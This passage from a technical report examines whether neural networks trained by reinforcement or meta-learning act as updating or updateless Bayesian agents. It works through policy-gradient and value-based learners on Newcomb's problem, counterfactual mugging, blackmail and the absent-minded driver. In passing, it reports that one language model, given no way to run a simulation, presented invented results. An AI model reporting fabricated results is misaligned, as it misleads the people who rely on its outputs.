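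Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, ran a fuller test on 14 kinds of task, each lasting 20 steps. In ten of them a recurrent network predicted the next observation from a source with hidden parameters. The other four were two-armed bandits, meaning slot machines with two levers whose payouts the agent has to discover. They trained the bandit players by policy gradient, to raise their total reward, and compared them with the optimal Bayesian player, which updates its beliefs after each pull and values a lever by

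Q(a) = Σ P(r) · [r + γ · (value of the best lever after updating on r)],

with the sum running over the possible rewards r from lever a, and with γ = 0.95 to make later rewards count slightly less. This is the backward calculation from the two-lever example. Across ten training runs per task and 500 test episodes, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian agents. The resemblance also held when the researchers ran episodes for 30 steps, ten more than in training.

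They also looked inside the networks. They could reconstruct a network's behaviour well from the Bayesian agent's internal state, but the reverse did not always work. They suspect that the networks keep unnecessary detail, such as whether a sequence ran heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads, where an ideal agent would keep only the counts. An updateless agent carrying out the best policy would need the same counts to know which act its policy prescribes, so these results don't show that the networks reason by updating.

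The networks' behaviour doesn't favour updating over updateless agents either. In all 14 tasks, the rewards depend only on the lever pulled or the prediction made, and the recurrent networks can remember the episode, so the Bayes-optimal policy is also the ex ante optimal one. The networks' close match to that policy confirms the proof, but an updateless agent would match it too. Mikulik and colleagues also trained some networks that could see only the last few steps. Short windows hurt performance badly, and on some tasks a longer window restored it almost completely. But they measured only these agents' scores, so the results don't show whether agents with poor memory act more like updateless ones.

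In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to name the best of a slot machine's five levers from a record of pulls and rewards. Each lever's average payout was a random number between 0 and 1, and individual payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. On 200 new machines, the transformer did about as well as Thompson sampling, an established method that draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. It also explored new machines effectively, though its training had never rewarded exploration. In a second task, the transformer had to find a hidden goal in a ten-by-ten grid. Given records of random wandering that had earned 1.1 points on average, it earned 61.5 on goals it had not trained on.

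Their main theorem is that if the transformer fits its training distribution exactly, which is a strong assumption, its behaviour has the same distribution as that of posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. The theorem also shows that updating beliefs doesn't determine how an agent acts on them. Suppose an agent sees one head from the mixed coins and earns $1 for correctly calling the next toss. Always calling heads earns $0.82 on average. A posterior sampler gives the 90% coin a probability of 0.9, so it calls tails a tenth of the time and earns 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = $0.756 on average. Lee and colleagues trained their transformer to predict which lever was best, and that loss is lowest when the transformer predicts each lever's posterior probability of being the best. Training by reward, as in Mikulik's bandits, instead favours the act with the highest expected return.

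Two papers from 2026 measure how closely the prior inside a transformer matches its training distribution. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used coins much like those in the example above, with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 at even odds. They trained one small transformer on these coins and another on coins whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, then tested both on the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between two ideal Bayesians with the corresponding priors was 2.290 bits, which matches the transformers' result to well within the margin of error of 0.015 bits.

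Harder sources required larger networks. In one such source, each token stood for a pair of symbols under a code that changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost about 0.14 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, while the ideal Bayesian predictor lost 0.038 more. Eight-layer transformers with more training reduced this excess to 0.040. Feder and Urbanke also scrambled the labels of a simpler source so that it no longer belonged to the training family. The transformer's loss then stayed close to that of a Bayesian predictor that kept the training prior.

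Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, argue against comparing only predictions, because different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. They had a trained transformer continue a sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence, which gives a sample of the model's beliefs about the hidden bias. For a transformer trained on coins of uniformly random bias, the samples closely followed the correct prior and, after 5 ones and 27 zeros, the correct posterior.

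In their other experiments, the transformer's prior depended on the number of hidden tasks in the training data. With only a few tasks, the prior was concentrated on those tasks, as the proof predicts. As the number grew, it spread towards all possible tasks, including ones that had never occurred in training, even though this gives a higher loss on the training distribution than memorising the training tasks would. With 32 tasks, a transformer learning linear regression first adopted the general approach and later shifted towards memorising. So anyone who treats the training distribution as the agent's prior has to allow for the fact that the learned prior can be smoother than that distribution and can change if training continues.

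### Tests on large language models

Evidence from commercial-scale models is more mixed. Some tests use data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian should make the same prediction after heads-tails as after tails-heads. Its current prediction should also equal the average of its possible predictions after the next toss, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose that after one head it gives heads a probability of 0.82. Another head would raise the prediction to 0.89, and a tail would lower it to 0.5, so the average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82. *Position* (2026), which argues that software coordinating AI agents should follow Bayesian principles, reports a 2024 study in which language models violated both requirements. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) states an intermediate view, that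 models are Bayesian on average over the possible orderings of the evidence but not for a particular ordering.

Violations like these could occur even if pretraining had taught the model to update. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next in documents, and in most documents order matters. A model that had learned the frequencies of real text perfectly could still treat the latest item in a list as more informative than the first, even when a researcher intends the list as independent draws. *Position* offers a related explanation, that the violations may come from the variety of the pretraining data and from how researchers write the prompts. The tests show that a researcher can't assume a language model will update correctly on a problem just because its training loss has a Bayesian optimum.

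Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their beliefs outright. In one test they invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the model the starting probabilities and the exact chance of every result. After each experiment the model had to give the updated probability of every class, which required only Bayes' rule and arithmetic. They ran five models 40 times each with reasoning switched off. All five drifted far from the correct posterior and put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The same gap appeared in a game of twenty questions.

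Three of the models could also reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning switched on, their errors on the protein task fell almost to zero, and one model, Gemma-4-31B, matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version, where the probabilities had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported invented results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. So current models can update when they have room to calculate, but their immediate answers are a poor guide to whether they can.

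Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated probabilities were consistent, such as whether the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to one. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models gave inconsistent answers in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Each conversation is a different context, and the pretraining loss scores contexts separately. A model that predicted perfectly in every context would reproduce what people tend to write after each question, and different people's answers to related questions need not be consistent.

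## The case that reinforcement learning teaches choice act by act

Updating and updateless agents can choose differently when rewards or observations depend on the policy. In such environments the standard learning rules don't reliably raise the expected reward J, because they treat a predictor's behaviour as fixed. On Newcomb's problem they move the learner step by step toward taking both boxes, which lowers its average reward. The first premise of the argument for updatelessness, that training favours policies with a higher J, therefore fails for these rules, though black-box selection would still favour one-boxing.

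### Splitting the slope of J

Take a problem with a single decision. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy takes action a, and r(a, π) for the expected reward of that action, which may depend on the policy as well as on the action. Then

J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a, π),

with the sum running over actions. Suppose a training step changes one of the network's weights by a small amount. By the product rule of calculus,

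slope of J = Σ [slope of π(a)] · r(a, π) + Σ π(a) · [slope of r(a, π)].

The first sum, the *action term*, is the effect of taking some actions more often and others less often while the reward for each action stays the same. The second sum, the *environment term*, is the effect of rewards changing because a predictor, or anyone else who anticipates the policy, responds to the new policy. On the lamp machine the environment term is zero, because pressing left on green earns 3 under any policy.

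Policy gradient methods estimate only the action term. The change they make to a weight, averaged over many sampled actions, equals that term. A developer can't measure the environment term from a batch of episodes, because the same policy produced every reward in the batch. They would need to know what the same action earns under a slightly different policy.

The textbook derivation for longer episodes leaves out the same thing. It differentiates only the policy's factors in the probability of an episode, because changing the weights normally does not affect the environment's factors. If a predictor reads the policy, the environment's factors depend on the weights too.

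Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods to later work, and no published paper seems to have applied them to Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging. The figures below for these methods are therefore this report's own calculations, which apply the standard rule to published payoffs.

### Three problems with a predictor

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, the open box holds 5, and the closed box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take one box. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p as well, as if it had drawn its own sample from the policy. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average and taking both earns 5 + 10p. The expected return is

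J = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so the slope of the expected reward J with respect to p, the probability of taking one box, is +5. This slope is the sum of an action term and an environment term. The action term is the reward for taking one box minus the reward for taking both at the current policy, 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. The environment term is +10, because raising p makes the closed box more likely to be full whichever act the agent takes. Policy gradient follows only the action term, so it lowers p.

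Suppose a single weight sets p, the probability of taking one box, and p is currently one half. Before scaling by the step size, taking one box earns 5 on average and raises the weight by 5 × ½, while taking both boxes earns 10 on average and lowers it by 10 × ½. The average change is −1.25, whereas the true slope of the expected reward J with respect to the weight is +1.25. If the policy starts out taking one box 90% of the time and the step size is 0.1, the average update brings that down to 10% in a little over 50 steps, and the average reward drops from 9.5 to 5.5. A developer who plotted reward during training would see it fall even though the algorithm was working as designed.

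A developer could save copies of the policy during training and keep the one with the highest average reward, which here would be the copy from the start of the run. This is black-box selection among the policies that policy gradient produces. It can preserve one-boxing if an early policy already one-boxes, but it can't move a run that started near two-boxing toward one-boxing.

The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresaw the act itself, the reward would depend only on the act, and policy gradient would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly while others who know the source code can predict the probabilities. The calculation also assumes that only the agent's draw gets credit for the reward, and the sign can change if the predictor's draw gets credit too.

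In counterfactual mugging the gap is much larger. Let p be the probability of paying Omega after tails, so that J = 4,950p. In a tails episode, paying earns $100 less than refusing, and tails comes up half the time, so the action term is ½ × (−100) = −50. The environment term is ½ × 10,000 = +5,000. Policy gradient follows only the action term, so it pushes towards refusing, although the true slope is +4,950.

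The $10,000 has no effect on the average update to the weights. The policy takes no action in a heads episode, so the algorithm has no sampled action to make more likely, however large the reward. Crediting every action with the whole return of its episode doesn't change this, because the decision to pay occurs only in tails episodes. A baseline that averages in the heads payouts doesn't change it either, because it lowers the score of paying and of refusing by the same amount.

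Training goes wrong in the opposite direction in the blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. Suppose the blackmailer samples the policy once and releases the virus only if the sampled answer is to pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. If the policy pays with probability p, the virus appears with probability p, and J = −150p + 50p² in millions of dollars. The best policy never pays and loses nothing. But whenever the virus has appeared, paying costs $50 million less than refusing, so the action term is +50p and policy gradient teaches the system to pay. It ends up losing $100 million in every episode.

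| Problem | Meaning of p | J | Action term | Environment term | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | 5 + 5p | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays after tails | 4,950p | −50 | +5,000 | +4,950 |
| Blackmail (millions) | Pays once the virus is out | −150p + 50p² | +50p | −150 + 50p | −150 + 100p |

Newcomb's problem doesn't separate updating from updateless agents, so a learner that takes both boxes there shows only that it chooses as causal decision theory recommends. In counterfactual mugging and blackmail, the learner ends up choosing as an updating agent would. The earlier proof that J splits by history explains why. At each history h, the action term multiplies the change in π(a | h) by P(h) and by V(a | h), the expected reward after updating on h with the environment as it now stands. The training distribution enters only through P(h),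 which changes how fast the policy learns at h but not the direction.

### What value-based learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues, who study value-based learners, use a self-driving car as their example of a policy-dependent environment. A developer could test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, find that careful days bring fewer accidents, and deploy a careful car. Once the cars are common, other drivers know that they avoid risks and may cut them off more often, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefit. The daily experiment couldn't have detected this, because other drivers didn't know which style the car was using that day.

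The paper models such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the situation and the action determine the probabilities of the next situation and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, those probabilities also depend on the policy. They are defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so the model defines what an agent whose policy is to take one box would earn by taking both.

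A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is best, given that the agent follows that policy. In Bell's version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to take one box would get 15 by taking both and only 10 by taking one. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent known to take both boxes gets 5 by doing so and nothing by taking only the closed one. Philosophers have debated whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues don't take a side, but they show that a large class of learners can settle only on ratifiable policies.

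Their main theorem assumes that, as training goes on, the learner takes an action with the highest estimated value, or close to it, with a probability that approaches 1. It also assumes that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values of the actions under the limiting policy. Under these conditions, any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable in every situation the learner visits infinitely often. If some other action were better under the limiting policy, its estimate would eventually be higher and the learner would move away from that policy. On Newcomb's problem, a learner that had nearly settled on taking one box would still occasionally take both, find the closed box full, and record a reward near 15.

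Standard value-based methods meet the condition on estimates if they keep a separate estimate for each action in each situation, never stop exploring, and use suitable learning rates. The environment must also be continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy produce only small changes in rewards and transitions. The theorem extends to neural networks if their estimates converge to the true values, though nothing guarantees they will.

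Exploration matters because a learner that stops trying an action needs to satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that never randomises meets this condition, including one-boxing. Suppose that early in training a learner mostly took both boxes and estimated the value of doing so at about 5. If it then had a run of successes with one box and stopped exploring, it would never correct that estimate and would keep earning 10. So a value-based learner can end up one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would earn more at its present policy.

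The theorem also covers counterfactual mugging, which the paper doesn't discuss. After the coin lands tails, paying earns −100 and refusing earns 0, whatever the policy is, so only refusing is ratifiable. A value-based learner that tries both options will settle on refusing.

### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only if the learner converges, and it doesn't show that a learner will. Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one.

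They illustrate this with *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Gibbard and Harper (1976). A man in Damascus knows that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and he can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to the city where he predicts the man will be. Let survival be worth 10, and let the man stay with probability p. The expected reward is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing, so the policy's expected reward is J = 20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Policy gradient moves p in the right direction here because its action term, 10 − 20p, is half the true slope.

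Many value-based learners do worse. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small share ε of random trials, so it always strongly favours one city and can't converge to the fair coin. With ε at 1%, its policy gives one city 99%, and Death will usually be waiting there. Its average reward is about 0.2 a round, compared with 5 for the coin-tosser.

A *softmax* learner does better because it gives every action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimate. A temperature setting controls how random the learner is, and it falls over time. Bell and colleagues simulated a softmax learner on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for most cooling schedules and over half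 a million for some. The learner reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling isn't always enough. In a specially built problem with three actions, the only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time, but near that policy a softmax learner's updates push it away. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner almost surely never converges. They conjecture the same for a more natural problem, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would draw every time and earn 0, the best possible average, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat rock. Mixing evenly is ratifiable but loses 3 a game on average. Simulations support the conjecture, since play kept shifting between the three moves in five runs each of a softmax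 and an ε-greedy learner.

A learner whose policy never settles could still take each action a steady share of the time. Bell and colleagues consider learners whose policies become nearly deterministic, in problems with a single situation. They prove that if such a learner keeps taking several actions, each a steady share of the time, those actions must earn the same reward when always played. That rules out a steady split on Newcomb's problem, where always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5.

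### Stable policies and optimal policies

Later work on this setting is mostly called *performative reinforcement learning*, the study of policies that change their own environment after deployment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the term and the basic definitions. A policy is *performatively stable* if no other policy would earn more in the environment that this policy brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it brings about itself. Stability is essentially ratifiability applied to a whole policy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and earns 5, while one-boxing is optimal and earns 10.

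*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose software approves or rejects loans by credit score. The software's approval rate gradually changes the average score of later applicants. In the paper's simulation, the approval rule that works best on the original applicants earns a different average return from the rule that works best after the population has adjusted. This is policy dependence without a predictor like Omega.

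Most methods in this field aim for stability. Mandal and colleagues retrain repeatedly, each time holding fixed the environment that the previous policy produced. They prove that a regularised version, which adds a penalty to keep the policy from changing too abruptly, converges to a stable policy if the environment doesn't react too strongly. In Newcomb's problem, unregularised retraining that starts from a one-boxing policy would switch to two-boxing in one round and stay there.

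*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption about how strongly the environment reacts and proves two results that bear directly on policy gradient. The first is that the ordinary gradient comes to rest at the policies that no small change could improve in the environment those policies produce. The second concerns Hedge, a learner that raises the probability of each action exponentially with its value. If Hedge also weights each situation by how often it occurs, the average of its policies approaches this kind of stability in any policy-dependent environment, however abruptly the environment reacts.

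The second result bounds how often such a learner takes one box. In Bell's version, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5p less than two-boxing would earn in the same environment. Mandal's bound, applied to these payoffs after rescaling them to between 0 and 1, implies that over 10,000 rounds Hedge takes one box less than 2% of the time on average. The proof doesn't assume that the environment is smooth or that the predictor is honest.

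Mandal also constructs a problem where improving each choice separately misses a better policy, even with the environment held fixed. A simplified version has two steps with two actions each. In half of the episodes, action 1 is safe and action 2 is fatal half the time, and in the other half the roles are reversed. An agent that picks at random survives each step with probability 0.75, and both with probability 0.56. Switching to action 1 at only one step doesn't help, since the agent still survives that step 75% of the time on average. A learner that adjusts one choice at a time therefore gains nothing by leaving the random policy. Switching to action 1 at both steps raises survival to 0.625, because the two choices are then right or wrong together.

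Hedge is one of many algorithms designed to minimise *regret*, the difference between what a learner earned and what the best fixed alternative would have earned against the same rewards. In Newcomb's problem, holding the rewards fixed in this way gives the one-boxer a regret of 5 a round and the two-boxer none, though the one-boxer earns twice as much. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses this as an objection to regret as a standard of rationality. In its version of Newcomb's problem, always taking the first action earns 0.75 and never taking it earns 0.25, but minimising regret requires never taking it. A causal decision theorist could defend the two-boxer's reasoning by replying that the rewards really were fixed when the agent chose, but would be conceding that the learner isn't maximising J.

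### Methods that estimate the whole slope

The missing quantity is well defined, so researchers can try to estimate it. Basu and colleagues prove a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that respond to the policy. It adds two terms to the usual expression for the slope of J, one for how rewards change with the policy and one for how transitions change with it. The reward term is needed in Newcomb's problem, where the policy changes what each act earns, and the transition term is needed in the blackmail case, where the policy changes how often the virus appears. In their experiments, an algorithm that uses all three terms got clearly more reward than two earlier methods that aim for stability.

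The algorithm needs a parameterized model of how the environment reacts to the policy, and a developer facing an unfamiliar predictor may not have one. The theoretical guarantee is also loose. In the case worked out in full, the algorithm comes within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step would collect that much in total, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

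Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the slope of expected reward without modelling the environment. They run slightly different policies, let the environment respond to each, and compare the average rewards. On Newcomb's problem, one could run a policy with p = 0.45, which averages 7.25, and another with p = 0.55, which averages 7.75. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the gap of 0.1 gives the correct slope of +5. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches an optimal policy if the environment reacts smoothly and if a bonus for keeping the policy random is strong enough relative to that reaction. Their analysis treats a policy as a table of probabilities, so it doesn't show that the method would be practical for a large network. The method is also close to black-box selection, because it compares the returns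 of whole policies.

Another option is to score policies before running any of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that compares candidate policies on Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the open box and 10 in the closed one. The predictor reads the policy with accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy beforehand, so the experiment shows correct planning without any learning. The true slope of J for this problem is 20α − 11, which changes sign at 0.55. The action term is −1 at every accuracy, so a policy gradient learner would take both boxes even against a perfect predictor.

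Bell and colleagues mention the related idea of training a network to predict the expected reward of an entire policy instead of a single action. In principle this avoids the failures they describe, but they add that it remains to be seen whether it is practical.

### The missing discount factor

Discounting can make the usual update fail to follow J even when nothing in the environment depends on the policy. Developers often multiply each reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, because the effect of an action on distant rewards is hard to estimate. The correct gradient of the discounted return discounts each reward by the delay since the action, and also discounts the whole update for an action by the time since the episode began. Most implementations leave out the second discount.

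*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. In its example, the agent first chooses whether to go on to a second situation, where it chooses whether to collect a reward of 1. Each choice has its own weight. If the update were the gradient of a function, the effect of the first weight on the second weight's update would equal the effect of the second weight on the first weight's update. When the agent has a 50% chance of taking each option in both choices, one effect is 1/16 and the other is γ/16, so they are equal only if γ = 1.

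They also build an example in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One weight controls every choice, and γ is 0, so the update counts only immediate rewards. In the first situation, action 1 earns +1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second, action 1 earns −2 but leads to +100, while action 2 earns +2 but leads to −100. Immediate rewards favour action 1 by 2 in the first situation and action 2 by 4 in the second, so the average update always favours action 2. The policy approaches a total reward of −99, while always choosing action 1 would earn +99. With the second discount in place, the update would count only the first situation, and the learner would choose action 1. They say that similar examples exist for values of γ such as 0.99 if episodes are long enough.

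Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them leave out the second discount. Only one of the accompanying papers mentions this. A later paper, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), accepts their result and treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

This matters because the updateless reading requires some average that training raises. If an update is not the gradient of any function, the training distribution and the reward don't by themselves define an objective that the learner is increasing. But the theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and a revision from October 2026 spells out its limits. An update can raise an objective without being its gradient. The result also does not transfer directly to the widely used methods PPO and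 TRPO, which optimise a substitute objective on a fixed batch of data, or to algorithms that learn from stored past experience. According to the paper, methods without the second discount work well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

Discounting is a separate problem from policy dependence, and solving it would not change the results for problems with predictors. With γ = 1, the usual update is the exact gradient of the undiscounted return in any environment that does not depend on the policy. Bell's version of Newcomb's problem has a single decision, so there is nothing to discount, and the update still points towards taking both boxes.

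## Which of the policy's decisions get credit for the reward

The usual learning rules leave out part of the slope of the expected return J because they treat a predictor's behaviour as fixed. But some predictors sample what the policy would do, so their predictions consist of the policy's own decisions. If the training algorithm also gives those decisions credit for the reward, it recovers the missing part of the slope. Whether policy gradient teaches a system to pay Omega can therefore depend on which samples from the policy the developer's code treats as actions.

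### When policy gradient follows the full slope

Suppose the environment draws k samples from the policy during an episode τ. Some may be ordinary acts, and others may be answers that a predictor collects. Let aᵢ be the i-th sample and hᵢ the history the policy received before producing aᵢ. Assume that the policy affects the episode only through these samples.

1. The probability of the episode is P(τ | π) = E(τ) · π(a₁ | h₁) · … · π(aₖ | hₖ). The factor E(τ) collects the environment's own probabilities, and the network's weights don't affect it.
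2. When a weight changes, the slope of this product is the product itself times the sum of the slopes of log π(aᵢ | hᵢ).
3. Multiply by the return R(τ) and sum over episodes. The slope of J is then the average, over episodes, of R(τ) · Σ [slope of log π(aᵢ | hᵢ)], with the sum running over all k samples.

A developer can estimate that average by running episodes and making every sample more likely in proportion to the return. This is ordinary policy gradient. Under the assumption above, its average update equals the slope of J. If the code leaves a sample out of the sum, the update omits that sample's effect on the reward.

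In Bell's version of Newcomb's problem, the action term of −5 comes from the agent's own sample and the environment term of +10 comes from the predictor's. Crediting both samples gives the true slope, and training then leads to one-boxing.

The result fails if the predictor computes something from the network's weights without drawing a sample, because the training code then has no sampled decision to credit. It also fails if the predictor questions a copy of the network. The copy gives the same answers, but standard training code would treat those answers as part of the environment.

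### The absent-minded driver

This problem can arise without a predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. So he needs a single rule for both, driving on with some probability p.

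If he drives on with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is J = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Always exiting earns 0, always driving on earns 1, and tossing a coin at each junction earns 1.25. The best value is p = 2/3, which earns 4/3.

Now suppose the driver has adopted this rule and arrives at a junction. Over 300 trips he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times, so he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein have him reconsider the rule, on the assumption that any new p will apply from this point on. He expects

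0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this calculation, changing the rule raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who always drives on with probability 1/3 earns only 1 per trip on average. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical, since the driver's preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction.

Policy gradient treats each junction as a separate sample. At the first junction, driving on is worth 4 − 3p more than exiting. At the second, driving on is worth 3 less than exiting, and the driver gets there with probability p. The slope of J is therefore (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. At p = 1/3 the slope is +2, so training raises p until it reaches 2/3. A policy trained this way never adopts the driver's revised plan, because that plan lowers J.

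Judged by average payoff, the driver's mistake is to count some consequences twice. Of his 300 trips, he reaches the second junction on 200. He counts the new rule's effect there once when he imagines being at the first junction and planning ahead, and again when he imagines being at the second. Policy gradient counts each choice once per trip.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because the driver controls only what he does at his current junction and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. At p = 2/3, driving on instead of exiting gains 2 if he is at the first junction and loses 3 if he is at the second. Since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3, he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is the policy gradient calculation divided by 5/3, the average number of junctions per trip.

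In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein accept that this assumption removes the conflict, but not that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should think of it as a one-off when he will face identical circumstances later. They also describe an alternative in which he assumes that the rule he chooses will also hold at any later junction, and keeps revising it until his beliefs match the rule. He then exits with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19 per trip.

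A change to a weight alters the policy at both junctions, as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver assumes. But for a small change, the total effect on J is the sum of the effects at each junction with the other held fixed, which is how Aumann and colleagues reason. The two ways of reasoning give different results only for large changes, and policy gradient makes small ones, so training avoids the philosophical question of which is right.

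Which decisions get credit matters as much here as it does with a predictor. Crediting only the choice at the first junction would make the update 4 − 3p, which is always positive, so the policy would end up always driving on and earning 1. Crediting only the choice at the second would make the update −3p, so the policy would end up always exiting and earning nothing. Developers who grade a language model's answers as a group face a similar choice about how to divide the credit.

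A value-based learner that records the average return after each choice has the same balance point, p = 2/3, where the average return is 1.6 whether it drives on or exits. A learner that always favours the choice with the higher estimate can't stay there, for the same reason that it can't settle on a fair coin in Death in Damascus, but one whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates could stay there.

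### Crediting Omega's query

In the simple design for counterfactual mugging, the environment gets Omega's prediction by sampling the policy's answer to the tails request. Suppose the developer now credits that answer with the return of its episode, just like an answer given after tails.

Let p be the probability of paying. Half of the episodes are heads, where a "pay" earns $10,000 more than a refusal, so they contribute ½ × 10,000 = +5,000 to the slope of J. The tails episodes contribute ½ × (−100) = −50. The true slope is therefore +4,950, whereas crediting only the tails answers gave −50. If a single weight sets p and p is currently one half, the average update before scaling changes from −12.5 to +1,237.5.

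Crediting the query also changes the training data. In every episode the policy receives Omega's request once and gives one answer. Agreeing earns $10,000 half the time and costs $100 the other half. A slot machine lever with those odds would produce the same data, and any standard learner would pull it.

For the same reason, the two kinds of agent no longer behave differently. An updating agent that can't tell the query from a real request also agrees to pay, like the earlier agent that suspected it was in a simulation. So a system that learned to pay in this set-up might be reasoning like either kind of agent.

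The set-up works only if the query looks like a real request. Suppose the query has a different format, and the policy agrees to a query with probability q and to a real request with probability p. Then J = 5,000q − 50p, and training teaches the policy to agree to queries and refuse real requests. That earns $5,000 per episode on average, more than the $4,950 for always agreeing, because the policy fools the predictor. Refusing after tails is optimal ex ante in that environment.

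In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that an agent could learn counterfactual mugging from experience. She doesn't see how any observation could teach an agent that Omega's payout depends on a situation that didn't occur. Crediting the query with the reward avoids her objection, because the $10,000 then makes agreement more likely whether or not the network represents Omega's rule. But the developer has to write the training code to assign that credit.

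Kosoy suggests letting the agent commit in advance, so that it can test Omega's behaviour. An ordinary learner that could commit before the toss would learn that committing earns more on average. Abram Demski, another decision theory researcher, replied that an agent might commit to something foolish before it had learned enough. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire. She also isn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

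### Causal reasoning by an agent that may be the copy

Crediting the predictor's query corresponds to the decision-theoretic idea that an agent facing a predictor should give some probability to being the predictor's simulation. The driver's 0.6 comes from the same kind of belief. In general, the agent gives each position a probability proportional to how often, on average, it would occupy that position while following its policy. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs *consistent*, and philosophers call the rule *generalised thirding*.

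*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a theorem from Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. The theorem covers problems in which decisions depend on each other only because the same policy makes all of them. In such problems, a causal decision theorist with these beliefs can endorse any ex ante optimal policy, in the sense that the policy is ratifiable. A later result shows that the policies the theory endorses are exactly those from which no small shift towards any action would raise J.

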